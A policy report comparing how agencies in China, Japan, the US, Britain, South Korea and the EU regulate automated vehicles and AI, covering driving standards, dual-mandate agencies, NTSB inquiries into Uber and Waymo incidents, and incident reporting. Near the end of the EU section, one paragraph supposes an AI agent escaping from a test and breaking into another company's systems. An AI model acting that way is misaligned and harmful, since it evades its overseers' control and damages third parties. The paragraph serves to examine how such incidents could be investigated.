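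Testing under the L2 draft was extensive. An analysis published by Finet, a Hong Kong financial news service, lists 46 track tests, a 72-hour road test, and further tests of how the car behaves when something fails. At 100 km/h, 72 hours covers about 4,500 miles, far short of the roughly 4 million injury-free miles needed according to RAND's figures. The road test can therefore expose a system that fails every few hundred miles, but it provides almost no evidence about rare failures. For those, officials depend on the maker's own design process, as aviation authorities do.

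The L3 and L4 standard requires the system to match a competent and attentive driver, and it focuses more on the company. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes its requirements, which include simulations, track tests, road tests and a safety management system that covers design, production and the period after sale. Officials assess the company's ability to manage safety and review its safety documents, and a third-party organisation runs confirmatory tests.

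An L3 car must also monitor whether its driver is ready to take over. The February 2026 draft required the car to be able to move out of the way of traffic and stop if the driver did not respond to a takeover request (Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026)). The draft also required a data recorder.

These requirements deal with part of the handover problem that the draft traffic law leaves open. The standard requires the system to switch off safely, so an engineer could fail a design that leaves the driver one second to brake. But the police would still hold the driver responsible for crossing the red light, because the system was off at that moment.

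These standards are mandatory in China, so companies may not produce, sell or import a product that fails them. MIIT, whose mission is growth, has also chosen to require its approval before a vehicle can enter the market.

MIIT has also joined in enforcement. In August 2026, it began a year-long campaign on vehicle quality with the police, the environment ministry and the market regulator, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Among other things, officials are to check whether makers have tested their driving functions adequately, whether advertisements match what the cars can do, and whether companies keep the logs that investigators need.

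### Why a promoter chose strict rules

Public anger best explains the timing of the L2 standard. The draft came out less than six months after the fatal Xiaomi crash in Anhui, which had raised doubts about how companies advertised L2 systems. Ge connects the draft with growing public concern about these systems. The text fits this explanation because it states that an L2 system is not automated driving, which according to Li was meant to curb slogans such as "zero takeover".

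But MIIT had already issued a recommended L2 standard in 2024, so officials were working on the subject before the crash. The crash more plausibly explains why the new version became mandatory and why it focuses so much on inattentive drivers. It explains the L3 and L4 standard less directly, because hardly anyone had an L3 car. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) does report, though, that this draft came after several accidents, some fatal, including robotaxi crashes.

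A ministry that promotes an industry has its own reason to care about crashes, which can reduce sales. According to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*, most new passenger cars in China have L2 driver-assistance functions, and more than 30% have the kind that follows a navigation route. A loss of trust would therefore hurt nearly every manufacturer. In the invented example, the industry ministry counted harm at half its value, so review had a benefit of 8 and a cost of 15. If each unit of harm also cost the industry half a unit in lost sales, the ministry would count harm in full without any change in its mission, and the benefit of review would rise to 16, just above its cost.

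Export reputation is a weaker explanation for why MIIT made its standards binding, though it better explains why they resemble United Nations rules. Ge describes the L2 draft as mostly consistent with the UN regulation on driver assistance, and MIIT says its L3 and L4 standard covers the core technical requirements of the new UN regulation on automated driving. This similarity lets manufacturers adapt one design to several markets with fewer changes. But a ministry concerned only with exports could have copied the UN texts, and SESEC found that the L2 draft differed on driver monitoring, switching the system off, test pass marks and data recording. Exported cars also have to meet the importing country's rules, whatever China requires at home.

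MIIT's control over market access matters more for the form of the rule. The ministry already examined vehicles before sale, so it could enforce a new standard by adding tests to a procedure its staff knew. METI and South Korea's science ministry had no such procedure for driverless services or AI products.

| | METI, Japan | Science ministry, South Korea | MIIT, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over market entry | None over driving permits | None for AI products in general | Decides which vehicles makers may sell |
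| What it did first | Trials and a target of about 50 places | Guidelines and a support desk | Pilots with selected makers |
| Binding duties | Other authorities' permits | In force since January 2026 | Standards in force from 2027 |
| Cost of a breach | Set by other authorities | Up to 30 million won, now suspended | The car cannot go on sale |

MIIT's control over market access cannot be the whole explanation, because the ministry used that control for years alongside standards that were only recommended, while L2 systems spread to most new cars. Something else must have changed in 2025, and the crash is the obvious candidate.

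Strict limits may also suit the largest manufacturers. The analysts on Finet expected the L2 standard to make the market harder to enter and to help move the industry away from the ruinous competition that Chinese commentators call "involution". Suppose testing and engineering cost each maker 50 million yuan. A company that sells a million cars would spend 50 yuan per car, while one that sells 10,000 would spend 5,000.

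Large companies are also better placed to know which rules are coming. In December 2025, state television showed a government-backed research centre and leading makers testing cars against the planned standards. One car changed lanes by itself when it met sudden roadworks at 90 km/h, and another swerved by less than one degree when a tyre burst at 120 km/h, well inside the national limit. An executive at the research institute of FAW, a state-owned manufacturer, said the institute had led work on 17 industry standards.

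Still, the rules' pressure on weaker firms does not prove that MIIT wrote them for that purpose. The same analysts thought that companies had enough time to comply and that stricter rules might raise demand by reassuring buyers. MIIT was trying to stop a price war among car makers in 2025, so it may have welcomed the pressure, but it could have applied it without designing a 30-minute lock-out for distracted drivers.

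MIIT still promotes the industry. In September 2026, it and eight other agencies issued a plan that calls for cars with automated driving functions to be in large-scale use by 2030 and to be substantially safer than human drivers. A strict standard is compatible with this ambitious target if officials believe that people will buy the cars only once they trust them. The two could conflict in 2029 if the cars are selling well but their safety record is mediocre.

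### What happened to agencies with a dual mandate

Governments have often asked one agency to both promote and regulate an industry, and have often regretted it. The US Atomic Energy Commission is the usual example. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, critics complained that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a disaster. In 1974 Congress split it into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the plants, and a separate agency that helped to develop nuclear power.

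The Federal Aviation Administration also had a duty to promote aviation. Congress removed that duty in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. Removing it did not prevent the 737 MAX failure, in which officials relied on Boeing to tell them how the aircraft had changed. An agency can depend heavily on a manufacturer even without a legal duty to promote its industry.

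In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling, leased seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue. Within about a month, the interior secretary announced that he would break up the agency because its missions conflicted. By October 2011, separate agencies had taken over revenue, leasing and safety.

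Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power, and critics blamed that arrangement for weak oversight before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. The government then moved nuclear regulation to the environment ministry. Anyone who proposes giving METI the power to approve driverless cars would have to explain why driverless cars are different from nuclear power.

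Governments tell these stories after disasters, when splitting an agency is a visible way to respond, so the stories may exaggerate how much the dual mandate was to blame. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) tested the idea more broadly by comparing the scores that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 programmes at 144 American federal agencies between 2002 and 2008. Regulators that also had other important functions scored on average 32% lower than other regulators and 17% lower than agencies that did not regulate, according to a review published by the Cato Institute. Their employees were also less likely to know how their work related to the agency's goals.

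The scores measured how well programmes met their own goals, as judged by the executive branch that ran them. An agency could score well by efficiently carrying out a weak safety rule. Agencies with several functions may also have harder jobs. The comparison is good evidence that these agencies tend to perform worse at what they set out to do, but it is not direct evidence that they write weaker rules.

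Carrigan disputes the usual account of the Minerals Management Service. The agency had deliberately separated its revenue staff, who worked mostly in Colorado, from its drilling regulators, who worked near the Gulf. Most of the scandals in the press, about gifts and sexual relationships with oil company employees, involved the revenue staff. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) adds that the two sides had trouble sharing production data, which suggested to Carrigan that regulation had interfered with revenue collection rather than the reverse.

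Leasing was different, because the people who oversaw drilling worked closely with those who leased the seabed. Carrigan finds more potential there for promotion to undermine safety. But the pressure came from outside the agency, as Congress, presidents and the public wanted more domestic energy. According to a review from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the pressure was effective largely because the agency's structure tied the two jobs together, which let it reach the safety staff.

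Splitting an agency also has drawbacks. The Minerals Management Service was created because an earlier agency had neglected revenue collection in favour of science, and Carrigan describes a cycle in which governments merge agencies to improve coordination, split them after a failure and may later merge them again. A ministry that promotes the car industry knows which sensors are about to reach the market and what a test costs a small firm, and a separate regulator would need another way to learn this.

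By Carrigan's account, existing rules are better judged by what the ministries do over the next year or two than by their organisation charts. South Korea's suspension of penalties ends in January 2027, when the government must choose between employers who want more time and users who have gone a year without the duties being enforced. MIIT's L2 standard begins to apply the same month. If car sales fall and manufacturers ask for a longer transition, a postponement would suggest that the 2025 crash had changed MIIT's priorities only briefly.

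## Setting up incident investigation, and why few agencies choose it

After a disaster, governments often separate the officials who promote an industry from those who regulate it. Incident investigators also need to be separate from the regulator, because the regulator may have contributed to the failure. The best-known model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress established in 1967 and took out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine a company, license a product or order a recall.

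### How a no-blame inquiry works

An inquiry starts when someone notifies the investigators. Airlines must report accidents to the NTSB immediately, but the board usually hears about road crashes from police or the news. It investigates only the few from which it may learn something new. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB learned of the crash the next day and assigned specialists in roads, vehicles, company operations, human behaviour and onboard recorders.

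The investigators then secure evidence before it disappears. For an automated car, that means sensor logs, video and the exact version of the software, which the company may replace within days. Uber gave the NTSB a playback of what the car's sensors had recorded before the crash. The board can issue subpoenas, but it still needs the company's engineers to explain data that nobody outside the company has seen.

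For this reason, the NTSB lets organisations with relevant knowledge join an inquiry as parties. In Tempe, the parties were Uber's unit, Volvo (which built the car) and Arizona's transport department. Parties supply documents and experts and help establish the facts, but they may not send lawyers as representatives or vote on the conclusions. A party could still try to influence how a crash is explained. The NTSB's main sanction is expulsion. It expelled Tesla in April 2018 after the company published its own account of a fatal crash in California during the inquiry. Tesla said it had withdrawn.

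An investigation ends when the board's members vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. The Tempe investigation took 20 months. Recommendations go to anyone who could prevent a repeat, but they have no legal force. The NTSB (2019) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to respond within 90 days, but NHTSA was free to reject its recommendations.

American law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a civil suit for damages, as the board explains in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). This gives witnesses only limited protection, because a victim's lawyers can still use the investigators' factual records and question the same people under oath, and the bar does not cover criminal trials.

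### Why other agencies find this unnatural

Suppose an engineer knows that her team released a driving software update that had failed a test with stopped buses. If she tells an NTSB investigator, the result will probably be a finding about how her company handles failed tests. Telling a police officer may amount to confessing to negligence. An agency that issues permits could use her answer to suspend her employer's permit, so the company will want a lawyer beside her. If an industry ministry chose the company for a pilot project, its officials have little reason to ask her.

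The findings can also embarrass the investigators' own employer. Officials who ask why a dangerous car was on the road will eventually have to examine their agency's decision to allow it. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, were partly due to failures in how the Federal Aviation Administration certified the plane. Even when an agency investigates itself honestly, people who lost relatives have no particular reason to believe that it did.

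Enforcement powers also make investigation harder. Once NHTSA's engineers conclude that a car is defective, the public expects them to seek a recall, and the manufacturer knows this from the start. The NTSB can discuss possible causes more openly because its conclusions don't automatically lead to action, though sometimes no action follows. Few agencies would choose work that takes a year or two per case and ends in advice when their legislature judges them by the number of fines, approvals or recalls.

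### What the NTSB found in Tempe

A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system was travelling at about 45 mph when Elaine Herzberg walked across the road, pushing a bicycle, where there was no crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle and as an unknown object, then classified her as a bicycle, apart from one more change. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

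Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a stationary object or as traffic moving along the next lane, when that record would have shown that she was walking into the car's path.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Engineers had built in a one-second pause before any hard braking because they worried about false alarms. They had also designed the system not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the crash. After the pause, the system sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gently, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

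The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much difference this design made. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared. At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away and moving at 19.9 metres per second. Braking at the limit, it would have stopped in 19.9² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 28 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was 22 metres away, too close to stop, but immediate braking at the limit would still have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 mph, which pedestrians usually survive.

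The person in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also treated her distraction as something the company should have expected. She had completed the same trip 73 times, and the board called her inattention automation complacency, which was also seen in drivers who used Tesla's Autopilot.

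Uber had done little to counter this. It had removed the second employee from each car. A camera pointed at the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The unit had no staff with a background in safety management, and it had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

The NTSB also found that NHTSA's voluntary guidance listed 12 safety topics for developers to consider but gave no way to judge whether they had done so adequately. Arizona did not review developers' safety plans before testing began. The board named insufficient oversight by the state's transport department as a contributing factor, although the department had been a party to the inquiry. Board member Jennifer Homendy said NHTSA had "put technology advancement here before saving lives", Krisher reported for the Associated Press.

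However, the formal statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to watch the road, and lists the company, the pedestrian and the state under contributing factors. The board does not assign fault, but many readers would read that statement as blaming her. Because its rule is to name a probable cause, the board gives one of many causes the most prominence.

### What followed from the findings

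Prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime in the same event. A local prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, and police recommended charging the operator with manslaughter, according to *NTSB US oversight of selfdriving vehicles is lacking*, a 2019 news report. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

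Criminal law worked as designed here, since the operator's conduct came closest to a recognised offence. But her conviction could not make any other test car safer. By the time the NTSB published its report, Uber had put a second operator back in its cars, let the cars brake hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. These changes came from Uber's own reviews as well as the NTSB's inquiry.

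The regulators changed less. The NTSB made six recommendations, and its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists which ones it has closed:

| Recipient | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA (two) | Require a safety self-assessment before testing, and evaluate it | NHTSA declined in March 2020, and the list shows no closing date |
| Arizona (two) | Require a risk plan with each application, and have experts review it | The list shows no closing date |
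| Association of state motor vehicle officials | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do the same | Closed in December 2020 |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought the unit |

A closed recommendation may not have been adopted, because the NTSB also closes those that were refused or overtaken by events. The only recommendation that was clearly easy to carry out asked an association to pass on information.

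NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such assessments for safety and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to make progress. This reflects the outlook of an agency that writes objective tests and has no reviewers to read a safety plan. The NTSB had accepted that no good measure of a driving system's perception existed, but it concluded that somebody therefore had to judge the whole plan.

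The voluntary approach produced little. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reported that 23 of the 66 companies with California test permits had submitted an assessment, and that an NTSB official thought some of the assessments read like "marketing brochures".

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have driven past school buses that had stopped for children with red lights flashing or a stop arm out, and two federal agencies are now examining the problem. No car has hit a child in these incidents.

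NHTSA began first, opening a defect evaluation on 17 October 2025 because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency's crash-reporting order had not alerted it to the incident because there was no crash. Officials reasoned that Waymo's fleet, which was driving two million miles a week, had probably driven around stopped school buses before. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a report under the order did prompt an investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

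On 3 December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to hand over video, incident records and an explanation of each car's decisions. A company that fails to answer faces penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million. Such a letter gets answers quickly, but it also ensures that lawyers will review them before NHTSA does.

Waymo had already found a cause, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). By its account, its cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, but an update released in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 recalled vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations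 linked to the fault.

Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so. Waymo thought its corrections were enough and refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

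The incidents continued, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own inquiry. By then the district had counted about two dozen cases, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo replied that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different failure from the one in the recall. On 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a five-lane street in Austin. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

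Changing how the car yields to buses would not have prevented this, because the car had yielded. The failure was that the car asked a person hundreds of miles away and trusted the reply. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the signals or the street layout may also have contributed. Waymo and the school district are both parties to the inquiry, and the NTSB could eventually address recommendations to either of them or to the state.

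NHTSA can also look at remote assistance. In its December letter, the agency asked about it and defined the driving system to include equipment and software outside the car. But NHTSA's investigation has to end in a decision about a defect and a remedy, so the agency concentrates on what the maker can repair.

In November 2026 NHTSA reopened the matter. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the agency was examining whether the repair had worked in 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, a later change may have helped, although a citation requires someone to see the car and report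 it.

| | NHTSA | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| Question | Is there a defect, and did the repair work? | Why did it happen, and how can others prevent it? |
| Main powers | Demand information under penalty, and order a recall | Subpoena evidence and recommend changes |
| Results | A recall in December 2025 and a new query in November 2026 | A preliminary account in March 2026, with the cause still open |

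Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, arriving in 2027 or early 2028. Waymo will have replaced its software many times by then. NHTSA's process is much better at getting a fault repaired quickly. The NTSB's advantage is that within two months it published an explanation that was missing from Waymo's recall report. Another robotaxi company could act on that explanation without waiting for the NTSB to determine the probable cause. Neither agency kept the cars away from school buses in the meantime.

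### Inspectors in Britain

The British government provided for incident investigation without waiting for a crash on the scale of Tempe. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary appoint inspectors to find out how automated vehicles cause harm and how to reduce the risk. Their job does not include establishing blame or liability. They will be able to enter premises, take evidence and require people to answer questions, and obstructing them will be an offence.

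Under the same Act, other officials can fine a company or suspend a vehicle's authorisation. The inspectors mainly need those powers to stay separate from their own work. They will be less independent than the NTSB, because the minister who appoints them also authorises the vehicles. Britain's air, rail and marine accident investigators have worked within the transport department for years and still publish reports that criticise it, so the minister's dual role may matter less in practice.

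The inspectors have no cases yet. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and until then police will lead most crash investigations.

### Japan's plan

Japan already has a committee that investigates crashes involving automated vehicles at Level 3 and above, but it cannot compel anyone. A research institute runs it on behalf of the police and the transport ministry. Its limits became clear when it examined an August 2021 crash in which an automated bus hit a visually impaired athlete at the Paralympic athletes' village.

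Yoshihiro Suda of the University of Tokyo, who chaired the committee, told a government working group in January 2024 that neither the athlete nor the traffic guide at the scene had consented to an interview (minutes, *Sub-Working Group on Social Rules for automated driving vehicles*, 2024). The committee concluded that the driver, the guide and the organisers' attitude to safety had all contributed, but Suda admitted that part of its account remained speculation. He wanted something like the Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigates air, rail and marine accidents, can question the people involved and is independent of the ministries it may criticise. He also thought immunity from liability might help in the long run.

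Bereaved families see immunity differently. At a later meeting, recorded in the Digital Agency's *The 5th Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Social Rules* (2024), a representative who had lost his wife and daughter in a crash called automated driving a "star of hope". But he said the public would not accept a system in which engineers and manufacturers faced no criminal punishment for building cars that break traffic rules. A country can have both prosecutions and no-blame inquiries, as the United States did after Tempe, but it must then decide whether police may use what witnesses told the investigators. Each exception makes later witnesses more careful about what they say.

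Harada, another member of the group, suggested that users, makers and the state pay into a fund that compensates victims. An organisation would analyse each crash, but its findings would change only the share each group contributed in later years, not who paid for that crash. An engineer's honest answer would then cost her company little in the short term. Harada conceded that such a large scheme was not very feasible.

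The government has now chosen Suda's model, at least in outline. On 21 July 2026 the Cabinet adopted a regulatory reform plan under which the Japan Transport Safety Board would investigate the causes of automated-driving crashes. According to Hamamoto's *Regulatory Reform 2026 x Mobility, Logistics and Transport* (2026), officials should reach a conclusion by around March 2027, the end of fiscal 2026, then submit a bill if needed. The plan covers L3 and above and is not limited to commercial transport, so it would include privately owned cars, although Japan's L4 permits were designed for local services.

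Suda's working group also discussed near misses. Under the proposal, cars would send data after an unexpected movement or equipment fault, and engineers would recreate the event in a simulator shared by several companies. If the data were used only to prevent accidents, it could reveal a problem like the one with the school buses before a journalist does. Companies would have to trust that the police could not request it.

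### Incident reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act takes a smaller step towards investigation, by requiring companies to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and the authorities expect a report sooner if possible:

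| Incident | High-risk AI systems, under Article 73 | Most capable general-purpose models, under the EU's code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The second column will have little effect for some time. The rules for high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing, were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars come under separate EU vehicle law. The duty to report incidents with the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and companies that signed the code of practice have accepted the deadlines in the third column.

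Article 73 contains one useful idea from accident investigation. Before informing the authorities, a company may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Waymo's fix to its school bus software shows why this is difficult. The company had good reason to install the fix at once, but anyone who wants to reproduce the fault needs the old version. A workable rule would let the company repair its product immediately but require it to keep a copy of the version it replaced.

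After a report arrives, the company remains the main investigator. It must also assess the risk and take corrective action, while the authority decides whether to intervene. In July 2026 OpenAI made a disclosure to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Such a disclosure gives officials only the company's account, and the company decides which engineers to ask and which logs to quote. The office does not have to publish a finding on the cause, so a competitor with the same weakness may learn nothing from the incident.

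The AI Office is also an enforcer. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the companies that make these models, evaluate the models itself and fine the companies. Those powers could support a thorough investigation, but they give a company's lawyers the same reasons for caution as NHTSA's daily penalties do. The US Federal Trade Commission's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, which covered security incidents, also give lawyers reason for caution.

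An NTSB-style inquiry into an AI agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company would include the victim as a party, because the victim's logs may conflict with the developer's. Logs from the cloud provider that hosted the test may also conflict with the developer's. Investigators would need the model version, the instructions the agent received and the settings of its safety controls. They would have to publish enough for other developers to check their own tests without showing criminals how the attack worked. They would also have to ask what the AI Office had known about such tests beforehand, a question the AI Office's own staff would find hard to ask.

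## Checking whether culture or something else explains a rule

If the European Commission's AI Office never publishes a frank account of its own part in an AI incident, the reason may be that its staff think like enforcers. Or the AI Act may be the reason, because it gave the office the power to impose fines and demand documents but no separate team of investigators. Either could explain the missing account, so its absence doesn't show that culture is the cause. Most AI rules have at least one rival explanation other than culture, and a forecaster who ignores the rivals will attribute to culture what a statute or a crash caused.

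### Five rivals to culture

In a 1989 summary of research on enforcement, Robert Kagan, an American scholar of regulation, named legal design, task environment and political environment as influences on how an agency behaves. Legal design covers the powers and duties in the statute. Kagan and Axelrad explain the other two in *Regulatory Encounters*, a collection of case studies. The task environment includes how easily inspectors can see a violation, how serious the harm is, how well firms could bear the cost, and whether there has been a well-publicised disaster recently. The political environment includes the strength of industry and campaign groups in court and in arguments over the agency's budget.

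Besides culture, five factors could explain an AI rule: the agency's legal powers, the nature of the hazard, elected leaders' priorities, industry pressure and the country's legal tradition.

The hazard being regulated is probably the alternative explanation that forecasters most often overlook. A ban with fines suits a car that runs a red light better than a chatbot that slowly makes a user dependent, whichever agency writes the rule.

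People often accuse an industry of capturing its regulator without saying what would count as proof. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) require both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. They interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying. These figures reflect what the experts had noticed or feared, not how often companies got their way.

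Under this definition, a strict rule can also result from capture if large companies wanted it to keep out smaller ones. China's strict standard for L2 driver assistance therefore doesn't prove that officials resisted the car industry, since the largest makers can most easily afford the tests. Wei and colleagues also describe "cultural capture", in which officials adopt the views of people in their social circle or people of higher status. After ten years of this, an outsider could hardly tell industry pressure from the agency's own culture.

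The case for national legal tradition comes largely from David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986), which compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States. *Exceptional Regulation* (Melnick, 1986) reviewed it with other recent studies that found American regulation more stringent and adversarial than Western Europe's, despite the country's reputation for free markets. *Environmental Enforcement* (Lofton, 2001) builds on Vogel's work. British environmental inspectors rarely imposed sanctions and regarded a prosecution as a failure, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency often measured its success by the number of enforcement actions and the size of fines.

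Lofton traces the difference between Britain and America to history. British companies deferred to a respected civil service, and many industrialists wanted to be seen as gentlemen. Americans had distrusted central power since the revolution, and executives looked down on regulators. A mild British rule might therefore reflect the country more than the agency. But national traditions also change, and Lofton notes that British regulation had become more open, centralised and legalistic over the previous twenty years, partly to comply with European law.

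### Three comparisons that test the rivals

Comparing agencies that regulate the same technology in the same country keeps the hazard, the leaders and the legal tradition roughly constant. In China, the police-led traffic bill holds carmakers responsible for violations, the industry ministry (MIIT) sets standards that a car must meet before sale, and the market regulator announced the recall of Xiaomi's faulty software. In Japan, the transport ministry examined the Eiheiji carts, while the public safety commission examined the operator's plan. In the United States, NHTSA wanted Waymo to repair the software its cars use around school buses, and the NTSB wanted to know why the cars kept passing the buses.

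In each country, the agencies divided the work much as their missions would suggest. This is the strongest evidence for culture in the three comparisons, but the agencies' legal powers vary along with their missions, so those powers could also explain the division. The NTSB, for example, had no power to order a recall.

Agencies with the same mission mostly write different rules in different countries, so mission does not determine the rule. China's police ministry mainly adapted its handling of violations to automated cars, while Japan's police required a permit. South Korea's science ministry suspended its fines, while China's MIIT wrote standards that can keep a car off the market. American car makers certify their own vehicles, while European authorities approve each type before sale. Consumer agencies are the most alike. The FTC and Italy's competition authority both concentrated on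 what companies told chatbot users, but China's market regulator can also order recalls.

National legal tradition explains some of these differences, though not in the way the older research would predict. The European Union now has stricter rules on driverless cars and general-purpose AI than the American federal government, the reverse of the pattern in 1986. The adversarial part of the American style has changed less. NHTSA needs tests so exact that a car maker cannot dispute the result, which makes sense in a country where companies readily challenge officials in court. Tradition cannot explain why the FDA reviews software before sale and NHTSA does not, because both work under the same Congress and courts.

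Kagan and Axelrad's book uses a stricter version of this comparison. Each of its ten case studies follows one multinational company that does similar business in the United States and at least one other rich democracy, so only the regulators change. The studies mostly found higher costs and longer delays in the United States and, more tentatively, often no better protection for the public.

Tesla's recalls over inattentive drivers offer a small example of the same design. The safety regulator oversaw the American recall, and the market regulator oversaw the Chinese one a month later. The two agencies have different missions and work in very different legal traditions, but they accepted much the same remedy, a software update with more warnings. The most likely reason is that Tesla had already written the update.

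Comparing the same agency before and after a change of government holds its mission and most of its statute constant. Under a new chairman, the FTC withdrew its order against the review-writing tool Rytr, and NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order. The White House budget office replaced its memo on federal agencies' own use of AI with one that kept similar elements. But according to the Federation of American Scientists, the new memo gave each agency more discretion and made consistent implementation harder. According to Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, the two administrations' orders and memos have different primary purposes.

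In the two agencies that regulate companies, the new leaders changed the targets and the burden much more than the kind of rule. The FTC still brings cases one company at a time, and NHTSA still relies on self-certification, crash reports and recalls. Elected leaders' priorities therefore seem to explain how strictly an agency regulates much better than they explain the form of its rules. One change of administration is little evidence, however, and China offers no equivalent because the same party remains in power. The closest comparison there is the leadership's wish to protect Chinese AI companies after ChatGPT appeared. The internet regulator's final rules were softer than its drafts but still required filings and assessments.

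### Ten rules compared

The comparisons suggest a way to score individual rules. Based on an agency's mission alone, one would expect police and consumer agencies to write behavioural mandates, safety regulators to require pre-approval, and industry ministries to prefer guidance with light or delayed penalties.

| Rule | Agency type | Expected kind | Actual kind | Fit | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
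| China's draft traffic law | Police | Behavioural mandate | Behavioural mandate and pre-approval | Partly | Hazard: people can see violations on the road |
| China's draft cybercrime law | Police | Behavioural mandate | Behavioural mandate | Yes | Legal tradition: other Chinese laws already contain many of the powers |
| Japan's L4 permit | Police | Behavioural mandate | Pre-approval | No | Legal powers: the commissions already issued licences |
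| FTC's AI orders | Consumer agency | Behavioural mandate | Behavioural mandate | Yes | Legal powers: Congress made general rules hard to write |
| Chinese market regulator's measures on assisted driving | Consumer agency | Behavioural mandate | Behavioural mandate and recall | Partly | Legal powers: a separate regulation provides for recalls |
| FDA's change control plans | Safety regulator | Pre-approval | Pre-approval | Yes | Legal powers: the law requires review before sale |
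| NHTSA's rules for driving software | Safety regulator | Pre-approval | Self-certification, crash reports and recalls | No | Legal powers: Congress chose self-certification in 1966 |
| EASA's proposal on machine learning | Safety regulator | Pre-approval | Pre-approval | Yes | Hazard: one failure can kill hundreds of people |
| South Korea's first year of the AI Basic Act | Industry ministry | Guidance | Guidance, with fines suspended | Yes | Industry pressure: employers want more time |
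| MIIT's driving standards | Industry ministry | Guidance | Pre-approval | No | Hazard: a fatal crash in 2025 |

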